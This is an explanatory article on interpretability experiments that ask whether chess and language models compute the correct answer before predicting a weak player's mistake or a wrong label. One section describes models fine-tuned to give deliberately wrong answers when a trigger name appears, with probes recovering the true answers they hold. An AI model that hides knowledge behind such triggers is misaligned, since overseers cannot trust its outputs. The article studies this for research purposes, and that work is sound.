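| Remove the later components | Predictions become more correct | Predictions do not become more correct |

The first two tests use probes. Researchers fit each probe, usually a weighted sum, to the network's activity after a certain layer, then try it on new problems. The last test is a form of ablation, in which researchers remove a component, for example by setting its output to zero, and measure how the prediction changes.

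A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Karvonen trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the activity of a language model trained only on written chess moves. They were right for 99.6% of squares. But probes can also do well on a network that has learned nothing. On an untrained network with random weights, they were right for 74.7% of squares, probably helped by the many empty ones.

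Karvonen tested whether the trained model used its internal board, which probes alone could not show, by erasing a piece from that board when the model was about to move it. The written record of the game was left unchanged. After the edit, 92.0% of the moves the model chose were legal on the altered board, compared with 40.5% without the edit.

### Maia-2 before and after it receives the rating

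Maia-2's design lets researchers compare its activity before and after it takes in the players' ratings. Twelve blocks of layers process the board alone. Two more blocks combine the result with both players' ratings, and an output layer turns that into scores for the possible moves. Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activity just before and just after those two blocks, using 500,000 positions from Lichess.

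One probe estimated Stockfish's evaluation of middle-game positions, which measures who is winning and by how much. It was more accurate before the rating entered the computation than after. After the rating entered, the probe was more accurate when the researchers gave the network a higher rating. The accuracy of probes for simpler facts, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, hardly changed with the rating.

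Tang and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy may be an adjustment for the imperfections of human players, which would mean the model computes first and then adjusts. But the last blocks have to prepare the choice of a move, so they may discard information about the position that this choice doesn't need, whoever is playing. That could explain the drop, although not why it is larger at low ratings. The first twelve blocks also never receive the rating, so they couldn't compute less for weak players. Evaluating a position is different from choosing a move, since a player can know they are winning and still not find the winning move.

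In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested the same network more directly. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2's top choice was a blunder at the lowest rating, switched to the engine's best move at some higher rating, and remained that move at all ratings above it. They also trained probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a particular square holds an opponent's piece with more attackers than defenders.

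These probes were right about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. A probe trained on the network's activity at the highest rating was right about 93% of the time at the lowest. This agrees with the earlier study, in which only the broader judgements depended on the rating. At low ratings, Maia-2 still represents which pieces are under attack, but it is harder to tell from its activity who is winning.

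Jiao and colleagues then tried to make the network choose the best move at low ratings. In one experiment they retrained only the output layer, separately for each of 71 facts, using positions where the best move deals with that fact and the move predicted for low ratings does not. In another they left the output layer alone and amplified internal features associated with the fact, with randomly chosen features as a control. The table shows how often the network then chose the best move in new positions.

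| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200 to 1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400 to 1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600 to 1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800 to 1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

An output layer retrained using only activity from the highest rating still chose the best move 80.0% of the time below 1200. Such a layer can only reweight the numbers it receives, so those numbers already held most of the information it needed when the unchanged network predicted a blunder.

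However, the retraining made each output layer's task much easier. If every training position has a poorly defended piece on e5 and the best move always captures it, the layer can gain a lot of accuracy just by favouring captures on e5. It must still select which piece captures, but that is easier than finding the best move without this regularity. The same bias may also explain why the retrained layers did badly on positions involving other facts, where they were on average worse than the original from the second rating band upwards.

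Jiao and colleagues conclude that the rating changes how Maia-2 uses information about the board more than how much it has. They don't claim this is the only mechanism. All 172 facts concern the current position, so the probes didn't test for plans several moves long, which weak players are especially likely to miss. The study also covers only positions where the network finds the best move at higher ratings, so it leaves out mistakes the network predicts at every rating.

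### Removing attention heads from Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues attach both players' ratings to each of the 64 squares in Maia-3's input, so every layer can behave differently for weak and strong players. This makes Maia-3 a better place to look for signs that a model computes less when predicting weak players.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined the version with 23 million parameters. It has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, and each layer has sixteen attention heads, which pass information between squares. Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn, at every hundredth rating from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the network's score for a given move changed, whether up or down. The average depth of the computation is then

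average depth = total of (layer number × size of change) / total of (size of change).

Litman began with forks, in which one piece attacks the enemy king and queen at once and so wins the queen. In 368 positions where a knight fork was the network's top choice at every rating, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers as the rating rose from 700 to 2500. It increased at each of the eighteen steps, and more than half of the increase came before 1100. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, the increase was between 0.52 and 0.55 layers.

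The average depth can increase even if the early layers contribute as much as before. Suppose a head in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6 and a head in layer 5 changes it by 0.1. The average depth is (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1) / 0.7, or about 2.4. If the later head's effect grows to 0.6, the average rises to 3.5, even though the early head's effect has not changed.

Litman found something similar in Maia-3. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating, for all four kinds of piece. It seems to connect valuable pieces near each other on a diagonal. Two other heads, one in layer 5 and one in layer 7, became four to eight times as influential on knight forks as the rating rose, and by 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect. The layer 5 head follows the pattern of a knight's moves and responds most strongly on squares from which a knight could fork two valuable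 pieces.

Litman interprets the network as doing some basic work on forks for all players and adding more specialised work for stronger ones. This favours the view that the network computes less when predicting weaker players. If it always found the fork and then adjusted for weak players, one might expect the late heads to be most active at low ratings, where the most adjustment is needed.

However, the experiment doesn't test the important case where the network predicts that a weak player will miss the fork, because the network chose the fork at every rating in those 368 positions. Ablation also measures only a head's effect on the final score. If a head matters less at a rating of 700, ablation can't distinguish a change in what the head computes from a change in how much weight later layers give its output.

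The computation for bad moves also shifted deeper. Among the moves that leave a piece free to capture, Litman took the one to which the network gave the highest probability and tracked it across the ratings. Its average depth rose by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, depending on the piece, even as its probability fell. So the shift doesn't simply reflect growing confidence in a good move. Perhaps some of the later heads compute what makes a bad move bad, which would matter more when predicting strong players, but the experiment doesn't test this.

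There is also little sign that the extra depth means looking further ahead, as human experts do. Litman compared checkmates in one, two and three moves, and in each case subtracted the shift for the best other move in the same position. The remaining shifts were 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers, too close together to distinguish. The main study covers only one size of network, although Litman reports that early results from Maia-3's 5-million- and 79-million-parameter versions look similar.

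### Changing the skill signal

Unlike Maia-2 and Maia-3, Karvonen's language model has to estimate the players' skill from their moves. To test whether the model used this estimate, Karvonen altered it. He took the model's average activity over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted its average over 2,000 games between weak ones. He then either added this difference to the model's activity while it played or subtracted it.

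Subtracting the difference cut the model's win rate against Stockfish's weakest level from 69.6% to 11.9%, while more than 98% of its moves remained legal. Adding it raised the win rate only to 72.3% in normal games, but more than doubled it in games that began with twenty random moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of those games as played by weak players, which supports Karvonen's explanation that the random moves had led the model to predict weak play.

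These results show that the skill signal affects how well the model plays, but they fit both routes. The model may have already worked out stronger moves and then chosen among them by the players' skill. Karvonen suggests this because probes read the board best in the middle and later layers and skill best in the last one. Or the added signal could have strengthened calculations that would otherwise have contributed little. Because the successful change was to a group of late layers, the model is less likely to have had to redo most of its work, but it still had several layers in which to compute something new.

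The experiment also measured how often the model won rather than how well it predicted human moves. A model can lose more often without making the mistakes that weak human players make, and Karvonen did not compare the altered model's moves with theirs.

### Text models that read false examples

For language models that read ordinary text, the most relevant evidence comes from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt's *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave models a list of examples with consistently wrong labels and asked for the next label. In a toy version, the list labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", and the next item is beet. The correct label is "plant/vegetable", but the best prediction of the writer's next label is "sport".

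The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the activity in an earlier layer to show what the model would have answered if it had stopped at that layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct examples as with false ones. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, in GPT-J between layers 13 and 14 for nearly every dataset. After that point, correct examples made the answers more accurate and false examples made them less accurate.

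They also removed the late layers altogether. The table gives average accuracy over fourteen datasets, with tasks such as judging a review's sentiment.

| Model | False examples, all layers | False examples, late layers removed | Correct examples, all layers | Correct examples, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
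| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

GPT-J's middle layers favour the correct answer, and its later layers partly reverse this, as we would expect if the model computed the correct answer and then adjusted it. The effect is much weaker in the other two models, and for GPT-NeoX it is within the margin of error. Even in GPT-J, a 16-point gap between correct and false examples persisted after the late layers were removed, so the false examples had already affected the remaining layers.

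Halawi and colleagues traced part of the adjustment to five attention heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads. When the model reaches "beet", these heads attend to the labels that followed other vegetables and raise the probability of "sport". Removing them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false examples, with little loss of accuracy after correct ones. Removing five random heads barely helped.

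The logit lens is a stricter test than a probe. It uses the model's own output layer, so a correct answer it finds is in a form the model can turn into words, while a probe may find information that only the probe can extract. Ablation can mislead, as Halawi and colleagues also mention, because setting a head's output to zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and that state may cause some of the change in its answers.

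In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make errors instead of showing them errors in the text. They fine-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared and to follow a fixed wrong rule when the name Bob appeared. They then trained probes on the questions with Alice's name and applied them to the questions with Bob's.

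The probes' outputs mostly matched the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's wrong one. On a scale where 0% means matching Bob's answers and 100% means identifying the correct answer as well as in Alice's texts, the best method scored 89%, and 75% when Bob's questions were harder than any in the probe's training data. Probes on the middle layers worked best, and those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers instead. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had earlier reported in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a probe trained without being given correct answers stayed accurate when they prompted models to answer wrongly.

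### Whether the network uses the correct answer

Results from the text models support "compute then adjust", those from Maia-3 lean towards "compute less", and those from Maia-2 fall somewhere in between. The difference may be partly due to the difficulty of the task. A language model can judge whether a review is favourable with little computation, so it may have the answer halfway through its layers and still have plenty left to adjust it. Maia-3's processing of knight forks depends on attention heads in the last few layers, which leaves less room for a later adjustment.

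All of these networks also have to predict many kinds of people. Maia-2 uses the same parameters for beginners and experts, so it makes sense for it to work out once which pieces are under attack and then use the player's rating to determine what follows. Mallen and colleagues' models had to predict both Alice's and Bob's answers. A network trained only on the pupil who never carries would not have this reason to compute 85, and these experiments don't show that it would do so.

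The network may also contain a correct answer that plays no part in predicting the mistake. For addition problems, Bob accepts a result only if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so he accepts 47 + 38 = 95. A model needs the true sum, 85, to apply this rule. When asked whether a city lies in the Northern Hemisphere, Bob says yes if it lies east of Greenwich, and a model can apply that rule without the city's latitude. On the harder questions, the best method scored 81% for addition and 92% for hemispheres. The probe found the correct hemisphere at least as well as it found the correct sum, although only the sum helps predict Bob's answers.

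In chess, it is also unclear whether Maia-2 uses its information about the board to predict blunders. Jiao and colleagues strengthened that information and measured whether the network chose better moves. To test whether it helps predict blunders, researchers would have to remove it while the network predicts the moves of low-rated players, then measure the probability the network gives to the blunders those players made. If that probability fell, the network would have been using information about the good move to predict the bad one.
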